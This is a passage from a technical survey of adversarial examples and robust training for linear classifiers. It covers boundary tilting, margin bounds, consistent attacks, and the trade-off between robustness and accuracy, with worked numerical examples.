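| Food | 1.89 | 1.62 | 2.34 | 2.10 |
| Image generators | 1.86 | 1.97 | 2.54 | 2.55 |

Even the hardest target needed only about two and a half times the untargeted change. As resolution increased, this ratio fell for seeds and food but not for the image generators, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect numerical error because the changes were so small. For food pictures and an average target, the extra L2 length needed for targeting rose from 1.7 to 3.2, and the ratio fell only because the untargeted change grew faster.

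## Does every accurate linear classifier have adversarial examples?

Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of images for which a linear classifier makes no mistakes and, by their definition, has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 pixel image is random noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it classified new images perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the left half and about equal on the right half.

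The smallest L2 change that takes an image with a black right half to the boundary raises each of the 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.5. The right half is then mid-grey, and a person would also place the image halfway between the classes. Raising those pixels by another 0.5 makes the right half white, so the image really belongs to the other class. As with the enlarged digits, having many pixels doesn't help the attacker, because those on the right are all copies of one strong feature.

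Under Tanay and Griffin's definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples if reflecting each class in the boundary produces exactly the other class. Reflection moves an input to the point directly opposite, at the same distance on the other side of the boundary. Hardly any real classes meet this condition, since reflecting a handwritten 3 will rarely produce a proper 7. The condition also depends on what the altered image looks like, not on how small the change is, so a classifier can fail it even if every successful attack is easy to see.

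Only one boundary can meet the condition. The reflection must map the average of one class onto the average of the other, so the boundary must bisect the segment between them at a right angle. This is the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer average. Its weight vector is the difference between the averages. Tanay and Griffin call the angle between this difference and a classifier's weight vector the deviation angle, δ.

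The deviation angle also determines the average L2 margin. Let D be the L2 distance between the class averages, and suppose the classes are equally common. If misclassified inputs count as having negative margins, then

average margin = (D/2) · cos δ

The average score of one class minus that of the other is the dot product of w with the difference between the class averages, because the constant b cancels. This dot product equals ‖w‖₂ · D · cos δ, and dividing it by 2‖w‖₂ gives the average margin, (D/2) cos δ.

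### Boundary tilting

Suppose each input has two features. The first is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is always 0. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) classify all these inputs identically, because the second weight always multiplies zero. But the L2 margin is 1 with weights (1, 0) and 1/√101 ≈ 0.10 with weights (1, 10). An attacker can change the second feature even though it never varies in the data.

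If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a classifier's weights can be tilted towards that direction until the boundary is as close to the data as we like, without changing any decisions on those data. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. Tilting towards a direction with very little variation has nearly the same effect. In one of their calculations, the data are normally distributed and vary a thousand times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the weights from 9 to 81 degrees towards the direction with less variation changes only 0.2% of the decisions.

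However, some tilting makes a classifier more accurate. Suppose there are three independent, normally distributed features and two equally common classes:

- The first has an average of 1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1.
- The second has an average of 0.1 or −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05.
- The third has an average of 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.001.

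| Weights | Accuracy | Average margin (L2) | Deviation angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1, 0) | 84% | 1.00 | 0° |
| (1, 40, 0) | 98.7% | 0.125 | 83° |
| (1, 40, 400) | 98.6% | 0.012 | 89° |

The nearest-centroid weights, (1, 0.1, 0), have the largest average margin but make little use of the second feature, which is small but reliable. The most accurate weights possible, (1, 40, 0), have an average margin one eighth as large, because an attacker only has to shift the second feature by slightly more than 0.1. Adding a weight of 400 on the third feature cuts the margin by another factor of ten without improving accuracy.

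Tanay and Griffin make the same distinction. If a classifier needs its deviation angle to reach its accuracy, they consider its adversarial examples acceptable for the sake of that accuracy. If the angle is larger than the most accurate linear classifier needs, they call the adversarial examples "type 2" and attribute them to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data that don't recur in new data.

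### How regularisation changes the angle

To show how training can produce this unnecessary tilt, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their black-sided and white-sided images with pure noise but kept the labels. No classifier can beat chance on new noise images, so the lowest expected error rate on new data with the same share of noise is 2.5%. A regularised SVM had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of about 3 degrees. An SVM without regularisation had a training error of zero and a deviation angle of about 87 degrees.

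The unregularised SVM learned a pattern of weights that happened to sort the 500 noise images by label. This pattern doesn't work on new images, but it dominates the weight vector. By the formula above, it reduces the average margin to about a twentieth of its largest possible value, or roughly 4 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel. The attack on this classifier looks like faint random noise. An unregularised SVM maximises the distance from the boundary to the closest training images, and in this case that left the boundary very close to all the other training images too.

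The same thing happened when Tanay and Griffin trained seven SVMs on MNIST 3s and 7s, each with a tenth of the regularisation of the one before. The deviation angle rose from 4 degrees with the most regularisation to 83 degrees with the least, so the average margin fell by a factor of about eight. Test error was lowest at the fourth setting. Below that level of regularisation, training error approached zero while test error rose, so the additional tilt only made the classifier worse.

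At the second, third and fourth settings, the weights moved away from the difference between the averages mainly along directions in which the digits vary a lot. At the last three settings, they moved towards directions in which the digits vary little, and began to look like noise. They never moved along directions with no variation, because these cannot help to separate the training images.

Strong regularisation makes an SVM approach the nearest-centroid classifier. If the penalty keeps the weights so small that every training input scores between −1 and 1, each input's hinge loss is 1 − y(w·x + b), where the class label y is 1 or −1. The gradient of the total loss with respect to w is then minus the sum of y·x over the training data, and the gradient of the penalty is proportional to w. The two balance when w is proportional to that sum, which points along the difference between the class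 averages if the classes are the same size. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, later studied more complex models by starting from how the angle between w and this difference depends on regularisation. This dependence also explains more precisely why, as Karpathy observed, less regularised classifiers were easier to fool.

Regularisation gives this protection only if it acts on the original pixels. Tanay and Griffin also trained SVMs after two common kinds of preprocessing. Pixelwise normalisation divides each pixel by its standard deviation. A pixel near the edge of the image is almost always black, so its standard deviation may be only 0.001. A weight of 1 on the rescaled pixel then equals a weight of 1,000 on the original, but the penalty is still that for a weight of 1. Whitening rescales combinations of pixels in the same way, so that the data vary equally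 in every direction.

| Preprocessing | Test error | Deviation angle (share of a right angle) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise normalisation | 1.2% | 0.95 |
| Whitening | 1.5% | 1.00 |

Both classifiers were slightly more accurate than any trained on the original pixels. After whitening, a change of only about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough for an attack, and even random noise could alter the classifier's decisions. Some combinations of pixels had varied only because of rounding errors, and rescaling had magnified that variation enormously.

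Tanay and Griffin count both cases as type 2. This is convincing for whitening, because a classifier doesn't need weights based on rounding errors. It is less certain for pixelwise normalisation, because their definition requires a linear classifier with a smaller deviation angle that does at least as well as the one with 1.2% error, and they don't present one.

### A limit that no choice of weights can beat

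Better weights can remove unnecessary tilt, but they can't increase the average margin beyond D/2, because a cosine is never greater than 1. The last section's bound from Fawzi and colleagues is closely related, but it counts every distance from the boundary as positive, even for misclassified inputs. With equally common classes and no constant, its exact form is

average distance to the boundary ≤ D/2 + 2MR

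where R is the error rate and M is the largest L2 length that an input can have. The extra term comes from the mistakes. Changing a misclassified input's margin from negative to positive adds twice its distance from the boundary, which is at most 2M, and this happens for a share R of the inputs.

The same reasoning works in other norms if D is measured in the norm that limits the attack. For L-infinity, D is the largest difference between the class averages in any single feature. In the last section's example with 10,000 weak features, each feature averaged 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, so no weights could have given an average L-infinity margin above 0.03.

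Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the limit with square images that contain one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They also make every pixel slightly brighter in the vertical class, by an amount a, and slightly darker by the same amount in the horizontal class. A person would see the direction of the line and might not notice the difference in brightness.

A linear classifier can only use the brightness. Every pixel lies on exactly one of the possible vertical lines and one of the possible horizontal lines, so without the shift in brightness (a = 0), the two classes would have identical averages and no linear classifier could separate them. For any a above zero, adding up all the pixels separates them perfectly. In images of 5 by 5 pixels with a = 0.02, this classifier's average margin is 0.1, which equals the maximum, D/2. Changing a vertical line into a horizontal one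 takes an L2 change of about 2.8, which is 28 times as large.

This weakness doesn't come from poor training, since no other linear classifier without errors has a larger average margin. Nor does it come from the task alone, because a nonlinear classifier can do much better. For images of 2 by 2 pixels, Fawzi and colleagues give a classifier whose score equals

(top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right)

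For any a, the score is 1 for either vertical line and −1 for either horizontal line. To bring the score to zero, an attacker has to make one of the two differences zero, which requires changing two pixels by 0.5 each, an L2 change of 0.71. The best linear classifier's margin is 2a, which can be as small as we like.

They also measured the limit on the 4s and 5s from the last section and on CIFAR-10 airplanes and cars, all scaled to an L2 length of 1.

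| L2 distance | 4s and 5s | Airplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|
| From an image to the nearest one of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| D/2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| From an image to the boundary of a linear SVM | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| From an image to the boundary of the best RBF SVM | 0.32 | 0.06 |

For the digits, D/2 is only a fifth of the distance to the nearest image of the other class, so most of the linear SVM's vulnerability comes from its linearity. The fitted weights account for the drop from 0.14 to 0.08, which implies a deviation angle of at least about 50 degrees. The RBF SVM, which has a curved boundary, was more robust and more accurate, with a test error of 0.5% compared with 7.0% for the linear SVM. For the photographs, the RBF SVM was more accurate but hardly more robust, so allowing a curved boundary doesn't always make a classifier much more robust.

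The full bound is much looser than D/2 in these experiments because the linear SVMs made many mistakes. With training errors of 4.8% and 14.5%, it allows average distances of about 0.24 and 0.35, even assuming the classes are equally common and there is no constant. Much of this allowed distance has little practical value because it comes from misclassified images, and being far from the boundary only makes those mistakes harder to undo.

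### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

When a small change to an input x flips a classifier's decision, the correct label may have changed too. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) exclude such cases. They assume that the correct label depends on a true score v·x, where v is a weight vector that the classifier's weights w only approximate. The label is either the sign of this score or random, with probabilities determined by the score. They call an attack δ consistent if adding it to x flips the classifier's decision without changing the true score, which requires v·δ = 0.

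The smallest consistent attack follows from the two-class formula with one extra step. Since v·δ is zero, subtracting any multiple of v from w leaves the attack's effect on the classifier's score unchanged:

w·δ = (w − cv)·δ for every number c

With a budget of ε, the score can therefore move by at most ε times the dual norm of w − cv. This is true for every c, so the smallest of these norms sets the limit, and a standard result in convex analysis shows that some perturbation reaches it. For a classifier with no constant, this gives

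smallest consistent change = |w·x| / (smallest dual norm of w − cv over all c)

For L2, the smallest norm is the length of the part of w perpendicular to v. If θ is the angle between w and v, that length is ‖w‖₂ · sin θ, so a consistent attack has to be 1/sin θ times as large as an ordinary one. At 30 degrees, it must be twice as large, and at 90 degrees, the two are the same size. If w and v are parallel, no consistent attack exists.

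Suppose the true weights are (1, 1, 1), the classifier's weights are (1, 1, 2) and the input is (1, 1, 1). The true score is 3 and the classifier's score is 4. The perturbation (2, 2, −4) brings the classifier's score to zero and leaves the true score at 3. It is the smallest consistent change in all three norms:

| Norm | Smallest change of any kind | Smallest consistent change |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 | 4 |
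| L2 | 1.63 | 4.90 |
| L1 | 2 | 8 |

Classifiers rank differently under this definition than they do by deviation angle. In the earlier example with three normally distributed features, the probability of each class depends only on the first feature plus 40 times the second, so the true weights are (1, 40, 0). A classifier with those weights has no consistent adversarial examples, although its deviation angle is 83 degrees and its average margin is small. The nearest-centroid classifier has a deviation angle of zero, but for an average input, a consistent attack on it needs an L2 change only 1% larger than an ordinary attack. A classifier with weights (1, 40, 400) is vulnerable under both definitions, almost entirely because of the third feature, which has nothing to do with the class.

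### More dimensions and more parameters

Vilucchio and colleagues calculate how often consistent attacks exist when the inputs are normally distributed. In their simplest case, the data vary equally in all d directions and a typical input has an L2 length of 1. The share of inputs open to a consistent L2 attack with budget ε is then the probability that a standard normal variable lies within ε√d · sin θ of zero. If the true score fully determines the label, the classifier's ordinary error rate is θ divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 30 degrees gives an error rate of 17%, and 1.8 degrees gives 1%. The table gives the share of inputs an attacker can flip with ε = 0.1.

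| Features | Any attack | Consistent attack, 17% error rate | Consistent attack, 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 38% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

High accuracy makes consistent attacks much harder, but if the angle stays the same while the number of features d keeps growing, these attacks eventually work on nearly every input. As in Ribeiro and Schön's example, this depends on each feature getting smaller as more are added. If each feature kept the same standard deviation, the share of inputs vulnerable to an L2 attack of fixed size would not depend on d.

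More training data reduces the angle, but when the number of training examples is a fixed multiple of the number of features, even the best possible training method leaves some error in the weights. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore describe consistent attacks as irreducible under their assumptions. They note an exception when the true weights are sparse or can take only certain values, because enough data can sometimes reveal such weights exactly.

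Accuracy and the angle θ are no longer closely linked when the data vary more in some directions than in others. A classifier can then be accurate despite a large θ if the errors in its weights lie in directions with little variation, as in boundary tilting. Vilucchio and colleagues compare classifiers whose weight errors are equally large but lie in different directions. Errors along the directions with the least variation leave the classifier more vulnerable. But in their example, where the angle is 60 degrees and the true weights lie along the direction with the most variation, the budgets needed to attack the same share of inputs differ by less than a factor of two.

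To study models with more features than the task needs, Vilucchio and colleagues let the label depend on d hidden numbers, which the classifier sees only through p noisy features. If p is larger than d, the extra features are pure noise. The attacker changes the hidden numbers, and the features change with them. They measure two kinds of error. The consistent robust error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong after the worst consistent attack, including those it got wrong before the attack. The consistent boundary error is the share it got right before the attack and wrong after it.

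When training was tuned for robustness, adding features over a moderate range lowered the robust error but left the boundary error roughly constant or slightly higher. Robust error is the sum of boundary error and ordinary error, so the improvement came from fewer ordinary mistakes, not greater resistance to attack. Both trends reversed when the number of features became extremely large relative to the training data. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models are more vulnerable.

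A small neural network trained on the same kind of artificial data followed the moderate-range trends. In experiments on images of handwritten 0s and 1s and of sandals and ankle boots, the boundary error again rose with the number of features, while the robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data. But the true score in these image experiments came from a linear classifier trained for the purpose, so the results don't show how often an attack could fool a classifier without changing a person's answer.

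### Harmful changes that are not consistent

An attack can change the true score without changing the correct label. In the example with true weights (1, 1, 1), the smallest L2 attack of any kind is (−0.67, −0.67, −1.33). It lowers the true score from 3 to 0.33, so if the label is the sign of the true score, the correct label is still positive. Most people would call this a successful adversarial example, but Vilucchio and colleagues' definition excludes it and includes only attacks at least three times as large.

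They acknowledge that their measures therefore understate how often an attacker can fool a classifier without changing the correct label. The ordinary robust error overstates it, because it also counts changes that make the classifier's new answer correct for the altered input. The true figure lies between the two. As a next step, they propose allowing small changes in the true score. Narrowing the range for real images would also require knowing the true score, which is rarely possible outside artificial data.

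## Can a linear classifier be trained to resist, and at what cost?

Adversarial training replaces each training input with the highest-loss version within the perturbation budget, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these altered inputs. For a two-class linear classifier, a formula gives this worst version, so the trainer can minimise the true worst-case loss. Training a deep network instead requires a search at every step, which may miss the worst version.

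### Training on the worst case

For logistic regression under an L-infinity budget of ε, the worst-case loss derived earlier for an input x with the label y (1 or −1) is

ln(1 + e^(−(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁)))

This is the ordinary loss with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from y(w·x + b), the score in favour of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

−q · y · (x − yε · sign(w))

where q is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class after the attack. The expression in brackets is the attacked input, so each training step is an ordinary step on that input. The trainer only has to recompute the signs of the weights each time.

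The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty of λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training subtracts the term inside the loss. An L1 penalty pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with a constant strength of λ. In adversarial training, each example pulls with a strength of εq, where q is the probability the model gives the wrong class after the attack. If ε is 0.1, an example that scores zero after the attack pulls with a strength of 0.05. One that scores 5 in favour of the correct class pulls with a strength of only 0.0007, while one that scores 5 in favour of the wrong class pulls with almost the full 0.1.

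The pull toward smaller weights therefore fades if the classifier can withstand the attack. If it can't, adversarial training keeps shrinking the weights of a model that already fits the data badly. An L1 penalty doesn't fade, and Goodfellow and colleagues found it much harder to use on a neural network for MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with over 5% error on its training data. Smaller penalties let it train but did not improve its test error.

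Rewriting the loss in terms of the margin shows another difference. Let M be the L-infinity margin of x, counted as negative if the classifier gets x wrong. The worst-case loss is then

ln(1 + e^(−‖w‖₁(M − ε)))

Adversarial training subtracts ε from every margin, while a weight penalty limits ‖w‖₁, the factor that multiplies the margins. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes adversarial training as translating the data relative to the loss and the weight penalty as scaling the loss.

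### When robustness equals regularisation

For support vector machines, there is a setting in which robust training and a penalty on the weights are exactly the same. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave the attacker a single budget c for the whole training set. The attacker can divide it among the inputs in any way, as long as the sizes of all the changes add up to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the training data, then

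worst-case total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + c · (dual norm of w)

The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). Changing an input by size s moves its score by at most s times the dual norm of w, so its hinge loss rises by at most that much. With a total budget of c across all inputs, the total loss therefore rises by at most c times the dual norm. Because the data are not separable, at least one input is on the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Its hinge loss is already positive and rises at the full rate, so the attacker reaches the maximum by using the whole budget on that input.

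An SVM trained with an L2 penalty on its weights is also the best defence against an attacker with some shared L2 budget. An L1 penalty does the same against an attacker with some shared L-infinity budget.

The equality does not hold if each input has its own budget, as in ordinary adversarial training. Suppose ε times the dual norm of w is 1. An input with a score of 3 in favour of the correct class has zero hinge loss before and after the attack, while an input with a score of 0.5 goes from a loss of 0.5 to 1.5. The attack therefore adds a penalty only for inputs that are close to the boundary or misclassified.

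### One strong feature among 10,000 weak ones

We can add one strong feature, with means of 1 and −1 in the two classes, to the earlier example of 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. All the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can shift each by ε = 0.06.

The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean. Its average score is 10,000 × 0.03² + 1² = 10, with a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.16, so its clean accuracy is 99.9%. The L1 norm of the weights is 301, so the attack lowers the score by 0.06 × 301 = 18.06. The average score falls to −8.06, and the robust accuracy is 0.5%.

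Adversarial training changes which features are worth using. A positive weight v on a weak feature adds 0.03v to the average score, but the attack subtracts 0.06v. A negative weight of the same size lowers the average even more. Any nonzero weight on a weak feature therefore lowers the average score under attack and adds random variation, so the best weight is zero. With only the strong feature left, clean accuracy falls by 15.8 points to 84.1%, and robust accuracy rises by 82.1 points to 82.6%.

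For independent features with equal standard deviations, the same reasoning gives the best robust weights at any budget ε. Each weight is proportional to the feature's mean after the attack has moved it towards zero by ε, and a feature with a mean smaller than ε gets no weight. With unlimited data, adversarial logistic regression finds these weights.

| ε | Standard classifier under attack | Robust classifier, no attack | Robust classifier under attack |
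|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.6% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| 0.02 | 89.6% | 99.8% | 91.9% |
| 0.025 | 78.3% | 98.8% | 86.3% |
| 0.03 | 62.0% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| 0.06 | 0.5% | 84.1% | 82.6% |

Up to ε = 0.025, robust training lowers clean accuracy by only about one point. Clean accuracy then drops sharply, because at ε = 0.03 all 10,000 weak features become useless at once. If their means varied, the classifier would lose them gradually as ε increased.

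### Why the attack has to keep up with the weights

The trainer might instead alternate between two complete steps, attacking the current classifier and fitting a new one from scratch to the attacked data. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* proves that this procedure may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

The strong-feature example shows how it fails. The attack on the standard classifier moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The best classifier for these data gives the weak features negative weights, and its accuracy on clean data is 0.5%. The attacker then shifts the weak features the other way, to a mean of 0.09, so the next classifier gives them large positive weights. Its clean accuracy is 99.9%, but the next attack cuts this to 0.2% and moves the means back to −0.03. From then on, the weights on the weak features alternate between −0.03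 and 0.09 and never reach zero. Dalvi and colleagues simulated a repeated game between spammer and filter, which cycled for much the same reason.

The paper also proves that its game has exactly one pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy, and that the classifier in this pair is robust. Minimising the closed-form loss avoids the cycle because the attack changes along with the weights. When a weak feature's weight changes sign, the attack on that feature does too, so the loss rises as the weight moves away from zero in either direction.

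### A limit for every classifier

Dropping the weak features costs accuracy, and a curved boundary might seem to offer a way around this. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that for similar data it does not. Their strong feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker can shift each feature by at least 2η, every classifier of any kind satisfies

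robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error rate

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, the highest robust accuracy possible at that clean accuracy.

The proof rests on two kinds of input that no classifier can tell apart. The first is a positive input with a correct strong feature, after the attacker has shifted its weak features by −2η. The second is an unattacked negative input with a wrong strong feature. Both have a strong feature of 1 and weak features with a mean of −η, so any answer is right for one and wrong for the other. The first kind is 19 times as common among positive inputs as the second is among negative ones. A classifier can therefore make up to 19 mistakes under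 attack for every mistake it avoids on clean data by relying on the weak features over the strong one.

More data doesn't help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. But the limit does depend on the perturbation budget ε. In the table above, the robust classifier had 99.8% clean accuracy and 91.9% robust accuracy when ε was two thirds of the weak features' mean.

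Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for p up to 0.975 and η of at least 4/√d, a linear SVM that minimises the ordinary loss has over 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, the SVM has an accuracy of p with or without an attack, for any ε below 1.

Linear classifiers trained on MNIST showed a similar pattern. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain level of correlation. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding the other pixels raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust.

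### How many more examples robustness needs

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it can take more data than finding one that is only accurate. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two classes with means θ and −θ. With d features, θ has an L2 length of √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1. Each feature has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d. A single training example x with label y is then enough to learn an accurate linear classifier, using yx as the weight vector.

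In one example, the data has 10,000 features with means of 1 or −1 and σ = 6. The learner averages yx over n training examples and uses the result as its weights. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.25.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% |

With one training example, the noise in the weights is six times as large as the true means. The noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the weighted features of a new input, but it doesn't cancel in the L1 norm of the weights, which determines how far the attack can move the score. That norm is 4.9 times what it would be with the true weights. Training on more examples averages out the noise.

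Five examples are still very few, but the number needed grows with dimension. Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging needs on the order of ε²√d examples if the noise is as large as their assumptions allow. They also prove that no learning method, linear or not, can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any method has an expected robust error of almost 50%, about the same as always giving one answer.

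They connect this to a neural network they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. It fitted its training images even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without one. This gap is consistent with a shortage of data, though it doesn't prove that more images would close it.

### Where a slightly nonlinear rule does better

Schmidt and colleagues' second model has features that are always 1 or −1. Each matches its class's fixed pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. One example is again enough for high clean accuracy if τ is at least a constant divided by the fourth root of d. Linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first replaces every non-negative feature with 1 and every negative feature with −1, one example is enough to resist any L-infinity attack with ε below 1. For example, an attacker with ε = 0.9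 can lower a feature from 1 to 0.1, but this step changes it back to 1.

When the attack budget is large, no amount of data would give a linear classifier the same protection. Suppose there are 10,000 features and τ = 0.05, so each feature matches the pattern 55% of the time and averages 0.1 in the pattern's direction. The ideal linear classifier weights every feature equally, and its average score of 1,000 is ten standard deviations from the boundary. Shifting every feature by 0.2 against the pattern lowers the average score to −1,000, so nearly every answer is wrong. No other weights can keep the average score positive, because the attack lowers it by at least twice what the features contribute. A linear classifier that uses only three of the features still gets 57% right under this attack, while rounding the features before classifying keeps accuracy at nearly 100%.

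Schmidt and colleagues chose this model because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. When they added a rounding step to neural networks for MNIST, the networks needed far fewer training images to become robust. With ε = 0.1, rounding alone gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. Rounding does not work for photographs, where intermediate brightness values matter.

### Telling 0s from 1s

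*Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, lists harder optimisation, larger data requirements and lower clean accuracy among the drawbacks of robust training. Its notes include an experiment with a linear classifier that separates MNIST 0s from 1s. Zhang (2020) repeated the experiment for a presentation also titled *Adversarial Robustness*, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L-infinity budget of 0.2. Robust training here minimises the closed-form loss directly.

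| Training | Mistakes without attack | Mistakes under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 (0.1%) | 1,872 (88.5%) |
| Adversarial | 9 (0.4%) | 45 (2.1%) |

The percentages here differ from Zhang's, which are 0.02% and 18.72% for ordinary training and 0.45% for adversarial training under attack. He gives two mistakes as a rate of 0.0002, so he appears to have divided by all 10,000 MNIST test images, although only 2,115 of them are 0s or 1s. Zhang says he could not reproduce the sharper drop in performance reported in the original tutorial, and this division probably accounts for most of the difference.

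Adversarial training cut the mistakes under attack by a factor of about 40, but the classifier made seven more mistakes on clean images. Zhang let pixel values go below 0 and above 1, so an attacker who had to submit valid images would do somewhat worse. The attack pattern for the robust classifier looked more like a 0 than the pattern for the ordinary one did.

A 0 and a 1 are unusually easy to tell apart because a 1 has ink in the middle and a 0 usually doesn't, so this pair has strong features in the sense of the earlier example. The result may not hold for other pairs, such as the 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked.

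*Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020) also reports little trade-off between robustness and accuracy. It trains linear classifiers to minimize the number of mistakes instead of a smooth loss. Adversarial training made them more robust on MNIST and the other datasets tested without lowering clean accuracy. But the paper measures robustness with attacks on a substitute model, and an attacker who knew the weights could do more damage, so this evidence is weaker than that from the 0s and 1s.

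### Do linear models lack the capacity to resist?

Goodfellow and colleagues consider it somewhat misguided to single out deep networks as vulnerable, because a large enough network can at least represent a function that resists attack. They argue that a linear model cannot be constant near its training points and also give different outputs for different training points.

This is true of the score, which has the same slope everywhere, but an attacker has to change the decision, which is constant on each side of the boundary. The classifier resists the attack on every training input if each one is on the correct side by a margin larger than ε. A linear classifier comes close to this on the 0s and 1s, even when ε is fairly large.

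Linear classifiers have less capacity to resist than classifiers with curved boundaries. A linear classifier can resist every attack on its training inputs exactly when the convex hulls of the two classes' inputs are more than 2ε apart, measured in the attacker's norm. A classifier with an arbitrarily curved boundary only needs each input to be more than 2ε from every input of the other class. The linear condition is stricter because each hull also contains averages of its class's inputs, and averages from the two classes can be very close even when no two inputs from opposite classes are. The images of vertical and horizontal lines that Fawzi and colleagues constructed are an extreme case, because the hulls would overlap without the difference in brightness.

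Whether a linear classifier has too little capacity to resist therefore depends on the data as well as the classifier. Its limited capacity didn't prevent resistance on the 0s and 1s, and extra capacity wouldn't help on the strong-feature data of Tsipras and colleagues. When features are always 1 or −1, adding a rounding step lets the classifier resist.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

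So far, adversarial training has lowered clean accuracy but improved robust accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove that with little data it can reduce both. In their model, one signal feature equals r/2 in one class and −r/2 in the other, and the remaining d − 1 features are random noise. The attacker can change only the signal feature, by less than r/2, so a classifier that used only this feature would never make a mistake.

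The trouble arises when there are fewer training examples than noise features. Some combination of noise features then separates the training data by chance. With n examples and noise of standard deviation 1, the margin from noise alone is about √((d − 1)/n). Training a logistic regression for long enough on separable data gives the weights with the largest L2 margin, and these combine signal and noise in proportion to the margin that each provides:

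weight on signal : weight on noise = (r/2 − ε) : √((d − 1)/n)

Here ε is the budget used in training. A larger ε makes the signal look weaker but leaves the noise unchanged, so the classifier relies more on the noise.

Clarysse and colleagues ran simulations with d = 1,000, r = 12 and n = 50. For these values, the ratio is about 6 to 4.4 with ordinary training, and the classifier's robust accuracy is about 98% against an attacker who can change the signal by 4.5. Adversarial training with ε = 4.5 changes the ratio to about 1.5 to 4.4. It lowers robust accuracy to about 70% and clean accuracy from nearly 100% to about 98%. The new classifier is less sensitive to changes in the signal, but the harm from its reliance on noise outweighs this benefit.

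In the example with 10,000 weak features, adversarial training helped because the attacker could alter every feature and the attack damaged the weak ones most. Here the attacker can alter only the feature that the classifier should rely on. The theorem also covers L1 attacks with a budget below r/2, because the worst L1 change goes entirely to the feature with the largest weight, which is the signal feature. The theorem does not cover L-infinity attacks.

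Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks that classify images. When the attacker could place a black square of 2 by 2 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image, adversarial training increased the robust error for small training sets but reduced it for large ones. It had similar effects against darkening and motion blur, which also hide information about the object. A defender with few examples should therefore test on attacked held-out data whether adversarial training does better than ordinary training.

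### Exact results from 2025 and 2026

Bounds like those of Schmidt and colleagues have unspecified constants. More recent work calculates the errors of adversarially trained linear models exactly, in the limit where the numbers of features and training examples both grow at a fixed ratio. Vilucchio and colleagues give a formula of this kind for the robust error, crediting it to Tanner and colleagues (2025). It applies to the simplest case from the last section, where the data vary equally in all directions and the sign of the true score determines the label.

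For L2 attacks, the formula depends on only two quantities, the angle θ between the classifier's weights and the true weights, and the scaled budget ε√d:

robust error = probability that |z| · cos θ + u · sin θ is less than ε√d

Here z and u are independent standard normal variables. A smaller angle reduces both the clean error and the robust error at any budget, so accuracy and L2 robustness never conflict in this model. Robust training can help only by bringing the weights closer to the true ones.

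With ε√d = 0.5, the robust error is 55% at an angle of 60 degrees, 42% at 30 degrees and still 38% at zero, where the classifier is perfect. That 38% comes from inputs so close to the true boundary that the attack changes their correct label, so it is not really a fault of the classifier.

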